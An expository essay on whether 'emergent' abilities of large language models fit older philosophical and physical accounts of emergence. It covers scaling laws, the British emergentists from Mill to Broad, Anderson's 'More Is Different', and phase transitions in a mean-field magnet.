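# "More Is Different" and philosophical accounts of emergence applied to language models

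## Language models, scale and the 2022 definition of an emergent ability

"Emergence" is an old term in philosophy and physics for when a complex system depends on its parts but has features that differ in kind from theirs. Since 2022, many artificial intelligence researchers have also used it for abilities that large language models have and smaller ones lack. They usually trace the word to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large collections of simple things show new behaviour that needs its own laws.

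It is unclear how much of its older meaning the word "emergent" kept when researchers applied it to language models. Suppose a model improves abruptly at some task when its developers make it bigger. Perhaps nobody could have derived the improvement from facts about the model, even in principle. Perhaps it only surprised people, or resulted from how the testers marked the answers. Or the larger model may contain some organised structure that the smaller one lacks. Calling the improvement "emergent" does not distinguish between these possibilities, which have different consequences for anyone trying to forecast or explain what the next model will do.

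### Scale and loss

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. The program computes the probabilities through a long series of simple arithmetic operations on the input and a very large set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. To produce text, it picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

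The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm goes through a large amount of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Programmers don't write in any rules of grammar or addition.

How big a model must be to count as "large" is a matter of convention. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, proposed a threshold of one billion tokens of training text, but admitted that any such line is arbitrary. Most people use "large" to refer to the number of weights instead.

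"Scale" here means the number of parameters in a model, the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. Google's BERT, released in 2018, had 340 million parameters and was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens of text. Its PaLM, released in 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. These measures usually rise together, but not always. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as its predecessor Gopher but used a similar amount of computation, so it was smaller by parameter count and about the same size by computation.

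Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The standard measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30.

Loss falls smoothly as scale grows. Kaplan and colleagues described the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020): when only one of parameters, data or computation is the bottleneck, loss follows a power law in that quantity. In its simplest form the law is

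L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the measure of scale, L∞ is a floor below which loss does not fall, A is a constant and α sets how quickly extra scale pays off. The exponent is often small. With α at 0.05, to take a round figure, ten times the computation removes only about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor. But the decline is regular enough that developers can fit the curve to cheap models and read off roughly what an expensive one will achieve. Researchers have traced such curves over more than seven orders of magnitude. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a caution: the slope differs between experimental settings, so the law is a local empirical fit and not a theorem.

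### The definition and an example

A low loss does not show whether a model can add, so researchers test that separately, and test scores do not always improve as smoothly as the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases where scores did not improve smoothly. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability directly by extending the trend from small models, and that scores typically stay near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and are well above it afterwards.

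One of their examples is three-digit addition, with results from GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The researchers drew pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 at random. They showed the model some worked examples, then asked it for each sum in English, such as what 556 plus 497 is. They tested models of eight sizes on 2,000 such problems and counted only exact answers as correct. The six smallest models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, scored below 1 per cent. The model with 13 billion parameters scored about 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion scored about 80 per cent.

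Memorisation does not seem to explain the result. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 addition sums. The wrong answers also included mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which look more like errors in calculation than gaps in a memorised table. Current models can solve much harder problems than three-digit addition, but the case remains the standard illustration of a capability jump, meaning a steep rise in a task score between one scale and a larger one.

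Wei and colleagues reported that the threshold for an ability can differ between models. On their arithmetic test, which mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 rose clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. They expected better training data to lower such thresholds. They also noted that GPT-3, when shown one worked example, did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested a different one, but PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without that change.

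Wei and colleagues adapted their definition from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022), whose essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* took up Anderson's slogan and used "emergence" for qualitative changes that come from quantitative increases in scale. Steinhardt counted both gradual and sharp changes as emergent and called the sharp ones "phase transitions", whereas Wei and colleagues treated sharpness as the defining feature of emergence.

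Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found the 2022 definition to be the most used in the academic literature, and the review *Emergence* (2025) reports more than 5,500 citations for the paper that proposed it. Other researchers have since argued that some of the jumps in performance come from the scoring method.

### What AI researchers mean by "emergent"

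Rogers and Luccioni found at least four meanings of "emergent" in the literature, and sudden appearance with scale is only one of them. Two of the others are opposites. Some authors call a property emergent because the model was not explicitly trained for it, while others do so because the model acquired it from its training data. Rogers and Luccioni remark that the latter could simply be called a learned property.

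"Not explicitly trained for" is perhaps the most common meaning of "emergent" outside the scaling literature. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* uses it when citing GPT-3's multiplication of two-digit numbers (which GPT-3 got right 29 per cent of the time). Rogers and Luccioni question what the phrase means. If it means that the model could not have learned the skill from anything in its training text, nobody has shown this for any ability, because there is no good method for tracing an output back to the text that made it possible. If it means only that the developers did not know the relevant text was there, the ability is *unexpected*, which is a fact about the developers. Their example is ChatGPT's ability to produce plausible-looking chess moves, which is unsurprising because the Web contains many recorded games.

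Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases where good performance comes with new internal structure, so that a short description in a few summary variables can replace the enormous one in terms of weights. An experiment on three-digit sums in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this idea. It used probes, which are small programs that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity. A probe designed for digits arranged in a circle, like the numbers on a dial, could recover them. This is evidence of internal organisation, though a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

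An ability can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. OpenAI's researchers also asked GPT-3 to restore words whose letters they had rotated, a task they thought unlikely to occur in ordinary text. Scores rose from about 5 per cent in the smallest model to 22, 28 and 38 per cent in the three largest. If they were right about the training text, this ability was "not explicitly trained for", but it shows no jump. Internal organisation does not require a jump either. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of fluid dynamics, which describes a liquid by bulk properties such as pressure without following its molecules, and involves no abrupt change.

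### Emergent relative to what?

Much of the confusion clears up once one asks what an ability is supposed to emerge *from*. We can call the facts relative to which something counts as emergent its base. Researchers who discuss language models use at least three different bases.

Base (a) is the weights and the arithmetic. The model's output can be calculated from the weights, the prompt and the random draws that select each token. For GPT-3 the calculation uses 175 billion weights, but each step is simple.

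Base (b) is the training data, the training algorithm and the random seed, which together determine the weights. The seed is a number that fixes the random elements of training, such as the starting values of the weights. Berti and colleagues list results in which the scores of models trained from different seeds fall into two separate clusters, which suggests that of two models trained with the same data and algorithm, one can show a jump in score while the other does not.

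Base (c), the one used in the 2022 definition, is a set of smaller models whose scores someone tries to extrapolate to a larger model. This is unusual by the standards of the older literature, because the smaller models are not parts of the larger one. OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, for example. When philosophers call something emergent, they usually have in mind a whole and its own parts, such as a tornado and the dust and debris that make it up, an example Rogers and Luccioni borrow from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Krakauer and colleagues treat some part-whole relation of this kind as a necessary condition of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also describes the two usages as related but distinct.

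If someone found a formula that predicted the 80 per cent from the scores of the small models, three-digit addition would stop being emergent in the 2022 sense, even though the relation between the large model's weights and its sums would be unchanged. The failure to extrapolate from small models is also no evidence that the large model's behaviour can't be derived from its own weights. Rogers and Luccioni think that language models are emergent in the philosophers' sense, because nobody can yet explain what the models encode by looking at the weights. But they say the same of most neural networks, including small ones that only sort reviews into positive and negative, so on their view this kind of emergence does not depend on scale.

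Philosophers say that higher-level facts *supervene* on lower-level facts when there can be no difference at the higher level without some difference at the lower level. Two copies of a model with identical weights, given the same prompt and the same random draws, produce the same text, so a model's behaviour supervenes on base (a). The converse does not hold, since two models with quite different weights could get exactly the same sums right. The weights in turn supervene on base (b), provided that it includes every detail of the training run, down to how the hardware rounds numbers. Supervenience fails for base (c), because OpenAI could have left all its small models as they were and trained the largest on different text, which would have produced a different model.

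A test score has a slightly wider base than the behaviour, because it also depends on the choice of questions and the marking scheme. Changing the marking scheme can change the score without changing any of the model's weights.

Supervenience means that the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the lower-level facts do. It does not imply that anyone can work out the higher-level facts from the lower-level ones, or that the lower-level facts explain them well. An *epistemic* claim, such as "Nobody foresaw that GPT-3 would add", is about what someone can know, predict or work out, and is always relative to that person's information and methods. An *ontological* claim, such as "GPT-3 contains a mechanism for addition that its smaller versions lack", is about what exists. Eclipses became predictable when astronomers learned to calculate them, but the eclipses themselves did not change. *What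 is emergence, after all?* (2025) centres the philosophical debate on an ontological question, how much causal autonomy the higher levels of a system really have.

The 2022 definition combines a claim about models, that an ability is absent from small ones and present in large ones, with a claim about forecasters, that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolation. Wei and colleagues join the two with "thus", and the inference is sound for the simplest sort of forecast, since extrapolating from scores near zero gives another score near zero. But a forecaster could track something other than the score, so other forecasts need not fail. Wei and colleagues reported that on six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores had not yet moved, although they could not use this to predict at what scale the scores would jump.

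## British emergentism from Mill to Broad

The first philosophers of emergence, whom historians call the British emergentists, also mixed claims about what exists with claims about what anyone can work out. They wrote between 1843 and 1925, when it was an open question whether physics could explain chemical bonding, let alone life or mind. Mechanists expected that it could. Vitalists held that living things contain an extra ingredient, often called an entelechy, that dead matter lacks. The emergentists disagreed with both, because they thought that a living body contains only ordinary matter but that matter arranged in this way follows laws of its own.

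### Mill and Lewes

The idea of emergence goes back to John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), though Mill never used the word. In the chapter "Of the Composition of Causes", he asked what happens when two causes act together. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, then in a given time the body moves as far north as the first force alone would have carried it, and as far east as the second would have. Anyone who knows what each force does separately can therefore calculate their combined effect. Mill called this the composition of causes and took it to be the normal case. It also covers causes that cancel out. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the level stays the same even though both have had their full effect.

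Chemistry seemed to work differently. Hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water, and Mill could find no trace of either gas's properties in the liquid. The taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. Mill called laws that take effect only when ingredients combine in this way "heteropathic". Vintiadis, in an encyclopedia article also titled *Emergence*, calls the additive kind "homopathic", a word that does not appear in Mill's chapter.

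Many of the old laws still hold alongside heteropathic laws. A compound weighs as much as its elements, and a living body still obeys the laws of mechanics. Mill also noticed that more of the same cause can change the kind of effect. For example, some heat may only expand a body, twice as much may melt it, and three times as much may decompose it.

Mill thought that chemists could not predict the result of a new combination, "at least in the present state of our knowledge", but he hoped they would find general rules linking compounds to their elements. He thought some properties of living things could never be predicted from their components. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, and he held that no knowledge of these would let anyone predict that a tongue can taste, because a conclusion cannot contain an elementary fact that was missing from the premises.

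George Henry Lewes supplied the word "emergent" in *Resultants and Emergents* (1875). He called an effect a "resultant" if one can trace it back to its components, as astronomers trace a planet's orbit to its motion along a straight line and its fall towards the sun. If one can't trace the steps, the effect is an "emergent". His example was water, though he wrote that someone might one day express the process that produces it in a mathematical formula, and "till then we must regard the water as an emergent".

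For Lewes, then, the label "emergent" partly depends on what people currently know. Water would lose it as soon as someone found the formula, as three-digit addition would under the 2022 definition. Lewes even conceded that every real effect is strictly an emergent, because nobody ever knows all the factors exactly. He also gave a reason unrelated to ignorance, though he did not separate it from the first. Emergents, he argued, come from things of unlike kinds acting together, and those things have no common unit in which they can be added up.

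### Alexander and Lloyd Morgan

The philosopher Samuel Alexander based a whole picture of the world on emergence. *The Order of Qualities*, part of his *Space, Time and Deity* (1920), describes a series of levels that runs from bare motion through matter and life to mind. In his account, when the processes at one level reach a certain complexity, the whole they form acquires a new quality. Alexander wrote that an investigator should accept this fact with "natural piety" because it "admits no explanation".

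He also wrote that the new quality is "expressible without residue" in terms of processes at the level below, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Interpreters disagree about what he meant. According to Vintiadis's *Emergence*, he believed that an imaginary calculator who knew all the lower-level facts and laws could predict every physical process in a brain but not its mental qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* notes that he called his view a kind of identity doctrine, and suggests he may have been closer to what philosophers now call weak emergence, on which the physical facts fully determine the higher-level ones.

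The biologist C. Lloyd Morgan applied the idea to evolution. *Lecture I. Emergence*, in his *Emergent Evolution* (1923), uses the example of carbon and sulphur. Before anyone had made their compound, a chemist could have predicted its weight by adding the weights of the ingredients. Lloyd Morgan claimed that nobody could have predicted other properties of the compound. After seeing one sample, a chemist can predict what the next will be like, so the unpredictability concerns only the first instance.

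Lloyd Morgan described an emergent step as a change of direction in a continuous course of events, with no sudden break required, and he accepted that ordinary additive effects always accompany it. He also argued that once life is present, the physical events in a body run differently from how they would have run without it. This is a stronger claim than saying that emergent things are unpredictable. If it were true, a physicist who tracked every particle in a living body using only laws learned from dead matter would get some of the particles' movements wrong.

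### Broad's definition

C. D. Broad gave the view its most careful form in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He asked why some things behave so differently from others, and why living bodies behave so differently from dead ones. He was not satisfied with the vitalist answer that living bodies contain a special component, an entelechy, partly because nobody had ever isolated one or transferred one from a living man to a corpse. If there is no such component, the difference must lie in how the parts are arranged, and Broad distinguished two theories of this kind, one mechanistic and one emergent.

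Broad's definition concerns wholes of the form R(A, B, C), in which parts A, B and C stand in a relation R to each other. In silver chloride, for example, the parts are silver and chlorine, and R is the way they combine. According to the emergent theory, all wholes of this kind share certain characteristic properties, and the same parts can also occur in other kinds of wholes. The theory adds that nobody could deduce the characteristic properties, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" not of the form R(A, B, C). A mechanist accepts all of this except the claim about deduction.

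If Broad's definition said only "in isolation", rather than "in isolation or in other wholes", almost everything would be emergent. His example is a pair of taps. Someone who has timed each tap filling a tank by itself cannot conclude that both together will deliver the sum of the two flows, because if the taps share a pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. Predicting the joint flow also requires a law about how the separate flows combine, and people learn such laws by observing combinations. Broad thought physicists had discovered even the law for combining forces by experiment.

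Broad allowed someone deducing how a whole behaves to study other kinds of wholes and apply any general laws found there. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will run, because its springs and wheels obey laws that can be learned from other things. But the person may not study wholes of the same kind, since that would mean observing the behaviour they are supposed to deduce.

Silver chloride seemed to fail this test. Chemists knew of no general law that gave the properties of any compound from those of its elements. Nor did they have laws about all silver compounds and all chlorine compounds that together would give the properties of silver chloride. They could learn those properties only by examining a sample. Broad wrote that, so far as anyone knew, the law connecting the compound's properties with those of its elements was "unique and ultimate".

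### How parts can determine what nobody can deduce from them

Broad thought that emergent properties depend on the parts. He wrote that silver and chlorine "completely determined" the properties of silver chloride, by which he meant that whenever these elements combine in the right proportions and relations, the compound has those properties, and that nothing else has them. The first condition amounts to supervenience, with the parts and their arrangement as the base. The second is stronger, because it rules out any other arrangement of matter having the same properties.

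On the emergent theory, parts can without contradiction determine a property that nobody can deduce from them, because the link between the parts and the property is a separate law of nature. Broad called it a trans-ordinal law, because it connects things of one order, such as chemical compounds, with things of the next order up, such as living bodies. If such a law holds, the property appears every time the parts come together in the right way. Someone who knows only the laws of the lower order still cannot deduce the property, however well they reason, because the deduction needs the trans-ordinal law as a premise.

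Broad saw nothing mysterious about such laws. Once scientists have discovered one, they can use it like any other law to make predictions and design experiments. He did not suppose that every feature of a living thing needs one. The power of reproduction might, but he thought that much of what the heart does could follow from physics, chemistry and the structure of the body. Living bodies share other properties, such as mass, with nonliving things.

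### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

In practice, a deduction can fail because the mathematics is too hard or because nobody can see atoms. To set these difficulties aside, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. The archangel can deduce the properties of silver chloride from the structure of the atoms alone if the mechanistic theory of chemistry is true, but needs a sample to predict them if the emergent theory is true.

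Broad then supposed, for the sake of argument, that chemistry is mechanistic, and asked what the archangel could work out about ammonia. (Anderson's 1972 essay also uses ammonia, but for the symmetry of the molecule.) The archangel could deduce that ammonia has three hydrogen atoms to one nitrogen atom and is a gas that dissolves readily in water. He could also predict what it would do to the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But he could not know that these changes come with a smell, or with the particular smell of ammonia, unless he had smelled it himself or someone had told him about it.

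Broad was much more confident about some cases of emergence than others. He thought that the laws connecting physical events with smells and colours must be emergent. He argued that one can describe a motion nobody has ever seen by giving its speed and direction, but nobody could form the idea of sky-blue without having seen a colour like it. He was less sure about chemistry and breathing, where any appearance of emergence might come from "our imperfect knowledge of microscopic structure" or from weak mathematics, and he said that he could give no conclusive example.

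### Two ways to read Broad

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Broad used an epistemological criterion for a metaphysical condition. He wanted to say that nature contains extra fundamental laws at higher levels, but he defined emergence by what someone could deduce.

Broad's archangel is meant to connect a failure of deduction to a fact about the world. When a human chemist fails to deduce something, the fault may lie with the chemist. The archangel makes no mistakes and overlooks no lower-level fact, so if he fails, the lower-level facts must be insufficient and some further law must hold. Vintiadis's *Emergence* reads Broad this way, treating the failure of deduction as a result of how the world is. Chalmers's modern definition of strong emergence also depends on what nobody could deduce even in principle.

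But Broad's words also allow a weaker reading. He qualifies his claims about actual chemistry with phrases like "so far as we know", and a reader who overlooks "even in theory" will take emergence to mean unpredictability, which is roughly where Lewes started. Two people can therefore both cite Broad when they call something emergent, even if one is reporting a new law of nature and the other a failed prediction.

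The ammonia example does not fully close this gap. An archangel who has never smelled anything may have no concept of a smell, and so be unable to state the conclusion he is supposed to deduce. That would be a limitation of the archangel and would not by itself show that nature contains an extra law. Vintiadis denies that Broad's point depends on limited concepts, but the sky-blue argument is about which concepts a person can form, so the objection seems fair.

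### Why the movement declined

McLaughlin's *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992) gave what became the standard account of the movement's end. He argued that the view was coherent and did not rest on any "philosophical mistake", and that it lost support because of advances in science, above all quantum mechanics, which arrived just after Broad's book. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new theory to calculate the bond in the hydrogen molecule.

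Chemistry had been Broad's most plausible example of emergence. He had written that nothing known about oxygen apart from its combinations with hydrogen gave any reason to expect the two to combine at all. Quantum mechanics explained why atoms form bonds, using general laws that physicists could learn from other systems. This was the sort of deduction Broad had allowed, and it left the emergent theory of chemistry with much less support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that molecular biochemistry later did something similar at the boundary between chemistry and life.

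In 1952, the philosopher Ernest Nagel used the thermal properties of solids to make a related point. Relative to classical physics, he wrote, these properties are not sums of the properties of the parts, but relative to quantum theory they are. As with the eclipses, the difference is due only to the change in theory.

Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (2025), dispute McLaughlin's history and argue that philosophers brought the movement down. In 1926 Stephen Pepper argued that an emergent property either depends on its base so completely that it adds nothing, or is independent enough that the view turns into dualism. The logical empiricists, who wanted to unify the sciences and get rid of metaphysics, regarded "natural piety" as a refusal to explain. Many scientists, however, thought that quantum mechanics favoured emergence. In 1931 the statesman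 and philosopher Jan Smuts told a scientific audience that an electron inside an atom is no longer a distinct electron, and in 1933 Niels Bohr wrote that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact. Hilbert and Sartenaer found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to the movement.

This is good evidence about why philosophers lost interest, but it has less bearing on whether the emergentists were right about chemistry, because what people believed about quantum mechanics in the 1930s does not determine what one can derive from it. Hilbert and Sartenaer themselves do not dispute McLaughlin's claim that emergentism is false.

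One of the early criticisms that they endorse also seems to misread Broad. Critics asked why anyone should be able to know the laws of motion in advance but not the laws of chemistry. Broad had never claimed that anyone could know the laws of motion in advance. He held that people learn both from experience, and that the difference is that a single law for combining forces works for every mechanical system, while nobody had found a comparable law for chemical compounds. It was not yet clear whether this was a fact about nature or about the science of 1925.

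McLaughlin defends the view as coherent. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* accepts that the theory is free of contradiction, but questions whether Broad or McLaughlin showed that a world could really be as the theory describes.

The reduction of chemistry is also less complete than the standard account suggests. Scerri, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, notes that nobody can strictly derive the structure of molecules from quantum mechanics. Compounds with the same formula but different structures have the same Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for a system's energy from which the theory calculates its behaviour. Acetone and propionaldehyde, one of Broad's own examples, both contain three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, and differ only in how the atoms are joined. This casts some doubt on Broad's assumption that, if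 chemistry were mechanistic, the archangel could work out a molecule's structure from its atoms alone. It does not restore silver chloride as a case of emergence, because Broad's definition lets the person making the deduction know how the parts are arranged.

The episode shows that failure to derive a property at a given time is weak evidence that it is underivable. In 1925 no chemist could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. One would expect this whether the properties were underivable or were derivable from a theory that did not exist yet. Suppose the chemists were certain to fail if a property was underivable and had a 90 per cent chance of failing if it was derivable. Their failure should then have raised the odds that the property was underivable by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Failure is stronger evidence when the people who fail already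 have a complete theory of the parts and can carry out the calculations, neither of which was true of the chemists of 1925.

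## Anderson's argument in "More Is Different"

In the four-page essay *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson, who studied solids at Bell Telephone Laboratories, argued that physicists could work out much less of the world from their theory of atoms than many of his colleagues assumed. By then that theory was complete for ordinary matter. Chemists in 1925 had no complete theory of atoms, which was partly why they could not deduce the properties of compounds.

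The essay is partly about professional status. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which uses known laws to explain phenomena. By this division, particle physics is intensive and the physics of solids is extensive. At a meeting on fundamental problems in the physics of solids, Anderson had heard a leader in materials science quote Weisskopf and urge the audience to accept that there were few or no such problems. The speaker seemed to think that only device engineering was left.

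Anderson accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same set of fundamental laws, but he objected to inferring from it that only the people studying those laws are studying anything fundamental. He thought that conclusion was false. He wrote that "we must all start with reductionism, which I fully accept", though readers sometimes take him for an opponent of it.

The word "emergence" does not appear in the essay, but McKenzie (2025), a physicist who reviewed the concept across the sciences, takes Anderson's title as the definition: an emergent property is one that a system of many interacting parts has and the individual parts do not. The 2022 definition relies on both unpredictability and discontinuity, but McKenzie says nobody has established whether either is necessary or sufficient for this kind of novelty.

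### Reduction and construction

Anderson distinguished the ability to trace a phenomenon back to basic laws (reduction) from the ability to start from those laws and work out the phenomenon (construction). He argued that scientists can have the first without the second. For example, a physicist studying a crystal can identify the electrical forces that hold its atoms in place, but a physicist who has only the equations, and has never seen a solid, must find the crystal among an enormous number of possible arrangements of atoms without knowing what to look for.

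Anderson arranged the sciences in a rough order, in which the things each science studies obey the laws of the one before. The order starts with particle physics, followed by many-body physics (the study of large collections of particles), chemistry, molecular biology and cell biology, with psychology and the social sciences at the far end. But he denied that any science is just an application of the one before. Each stage requires new laws and concepts, and he thought that finding them takes as much inspiration as finding the laws of particle physics did.

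Anderson attributed the failure of construction to scale and complexity. He wrote that nobody can understand a large aggregate of particles by "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles". This is the essay's closest match to the 2022 definition of an emergent ability, although small language models, unlike his few particles, are not the same kind of thing as the parts of the larger system.

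Different fundamental laws can matter at different scales. Cosmologists, for example, need general relativity, while atomic physicists need quantum mechanics. Anderson said this was not his point, because electrodynamics and quantum theory cover nearly everything he discusses. He therefore did not need Broad's trans-ordinal laws, the extra laws of nature that were supposed to connect one level with the next.

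Anderson's best evidence for the gap between reduction and construction is superconductivity, the ability of some cold metals to carry a current without resistance. According to him, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it thirty years before they did so. He was presumably counting from the arrival of quantum mechanics in the 1920s to 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published their theory.

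Superconductivity also shows that failing to derive a phenomenon from known laws does not prove that it cannot be derived. The chemists of 1925 had an incomplete theory, but the physicists who tried to explain superconductivity in the 1930s and 1940s had the right laws and still failed. They lacked the right idea about how electrons behave collectively, and knowing the equations was not enough to find it. Someone who concluded in 1950 that superconductivity was underivable would have been wrong.

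Anderson still valued reduction as a method. He thought Brian Josephson probably would not have discovered the Josephson effect, which involves currents between superconductors, without understanding what happens inside a superconductor. He also expected great things from reducing genetics to biochemistry, and he criticised a then-recent article for advising scientists to stay in their own fields rather than connect them.

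### From ammonia to crystals

Anderson discussed molecules of increasing size to show how large collections of particles come to differ from small ones. He began with ammonia, the gas whose smell Broad's archangel could not predict. Chemists describe the ammonia molecule as a pyramid, with three positively charged hydrogen atoms at the base and a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top. A molecule with this structure should have an electric dipole moment, meaning that one end is positive and the other negative.

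As a graduate student, Anderson found this puzzling, because his professor was teaching him that nothing has a dipole moment. The professor argued from symmetry. The relevant laws are the same for left and right, and in quantum mechanics a stationary state, one that does not change with time, must have the same symmetry as the laws. A pyramid pointing one way lacks that symmetry.

The solution is that the pyramid is not a stationary state. The nitrogen atom can pass through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. This turns the molecule inside out about 3 × 10^10 times a second. The stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse, and it has no dipole moment. It is therefore consistent with the laws, even though a chemist has to think about the pyramid to understand the molecule.

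Anderson then turned to heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape as ammonia and twice the mass, and he put its inversion rate at a tenth of ammonia's, or about three billion times a second. Phosphorus trifluoride has much heavier fluorine atoms in place of the hydrogens. Nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate, although theory implied that a molecule prepared in one orientation would invert in a reasonable time.

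Sugar has about 40 atoms and comes in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things make only one of the two, and neither tunnelling nor thermal motion at normal temperatures ever turns it into the other. Anderson wrote that at this point one has to forget about inversion and ignore the symmetry between left and right. The laws of physics still have that symmetry, because a chemist who makes sugar near equilibrium gets equal amounts of both forms on average, although nobody could tell this from a single molecule.

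The last example in the series is a type of crystal in which each repeating unit has a dipole moment and the moments add up across the whole crystal. Reversing all the moments gives another state with exactly the same energy. But the crystal is so large that neither heat nor tunnelling could turn one state into the other, even over the age of the universe.

Physicists call this broken symmetry, meaning that the system's state has less symmetry than the laws governing it. The term also covers the regular spacing of atoms in any crystal, because the laws are the same at every point in space but a crystal has atoms only at some points. A crystal is therefore less symmetrical than empty space, although people tend to think of crystals as highly symmetrical.

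Broken symmetry also explains why a ruler moves as a whole when someone pushes one end. The atoms in a solid have a fixed spacing, which takes energy to disturb. Anderson called this behaviour rigidity, and thought the resistance-free currents in superconductors were a related effect.

Symmetry does not break at any particular size in the series of molecules. Inversions become rarer as the molecules get larger, from billions a second to less than one in the age of the universe, so the point at which someone ignores them depends on how long they are prepared to wait. To get a sharp distinction, physicists consider the limit in which the number of particles, N, becomes infinite. The time between inversions then becomes infinite too, and the two states are completely separate. Anderson held that in this limit matter undergoes "mathematically sharp, singular 'phase transitions'", which are abrupt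 changes in a system's large-scale organisation as one condition, such as temperature, changes.

### A magnet that orders at one temperature

A simple model of a magnet shows what "mathematically sharp" means. The model has N atoms, each with a spin that points either up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, so they tend to line up at low temperatures, but heat disrupts this alignment. The magnetisation m is the average of all the spins, so it is 1 if they all point up and 0 if half point up and half point down.

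Consider first a single spin in a magnetic field. Statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the probabilities of its microscopic states, makes the probability of "up" proportional to e^h and the probability of "down" proportional to e^(−h), where h is the strength of the field's pull divided by the temperature. The average spin is therefore

(e^h − e^(−h)) / (e^h + e^(−h)) = tanh h

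In a real magnet each spin responds to its own neighbours. The mean-field approximation replaces these neighbours with an average spin, so that every spin feels a pull proportional to m. If there is no outside field, h equals m·Tc/T, where T is the temperature and Tc is a constant that depends on how strongly the spins interact. Since m is itself the average spin, it has to satisfy

m = tanh(m·Tc/T)

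One way to solve this equation is to guess a value of m, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. At T = 1.1 Tc, a guess of 0.1 gives 0.091, then 0.082, and keeps shrinking towards zero. A small chance alignment of the spins therefore dies away, and m = 0 is the only solution. At T = 0.9 Tc, the same guess gives 0.111, then 0.122, and keeps growing until it settles at about 0.53. Zero still satisfies the equation, but the slightest alignment now grows and moves the magnet away from it.

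The change happens exactly at Tc. Above Tc the magnetisation is zero. Below Tc it rises continuously from zero, but so steeply that at 0.99 Tc it is already about 0.17. At half of Tc it is 0.96. The equation also illustrates broken symmetry. Nothing in the model favours up over down, so if m = 0.53 is a solution then so is m = −0.53, but the magnet has to be in one state or the other.

A physicist who cooled this magnet from 2 Tc to Tc and recorded only m would get zero every time, and might well predict zero for lower temperatures too. That prediction would be wrong, even though the whole curve follows from one short equation. So a result can be impossible to extrapolate from a particular set of measurements and still be easy to derive.

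No magnet with a finite number of atoms has a perfectly sharp transition. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) explain why in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*. Statistical mechanics calculates a system's bulk properties from its partition function, a sum with one term, e^(−E/kT), for each possible arrangement of the parts, where E is the arrangement's energy, T is the temperature and k is a constant. Each term varies smoothly with temperature. A magnet with four spins has 16 arrangements and one with 10^22 spins has 2^(10^22), but both numbers are finite, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. The curves calculated from it may bend very tightly, but only an infinite system's curves can have corners.

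Butterfield and Bouatta admit that this argument is not a rigorous theorem, though it holds under widely applicable assumptions. Physicists did not find it obvious. At a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals, Hendrik Kramers called a vote on whether phase transitions require an infinite system.

We can calculate how rounded the transition is in a magnet where each of N spins interacts equally with every other. The mean-field equation becomes exact for this magnet as N grows. At 1.1 Tc, the infinite magnet has no magnetisation, but chance alignments in a finite one produce a typical magnetisation of about √(11/N), in one direction or the other. That is 0.03 for 10,000 spins and 0.003 for a million. For the roughly 10^22 atoms in a piece of iron small enough to hold, it is about 3 × 10^(−11), too small to distinguish from zero.

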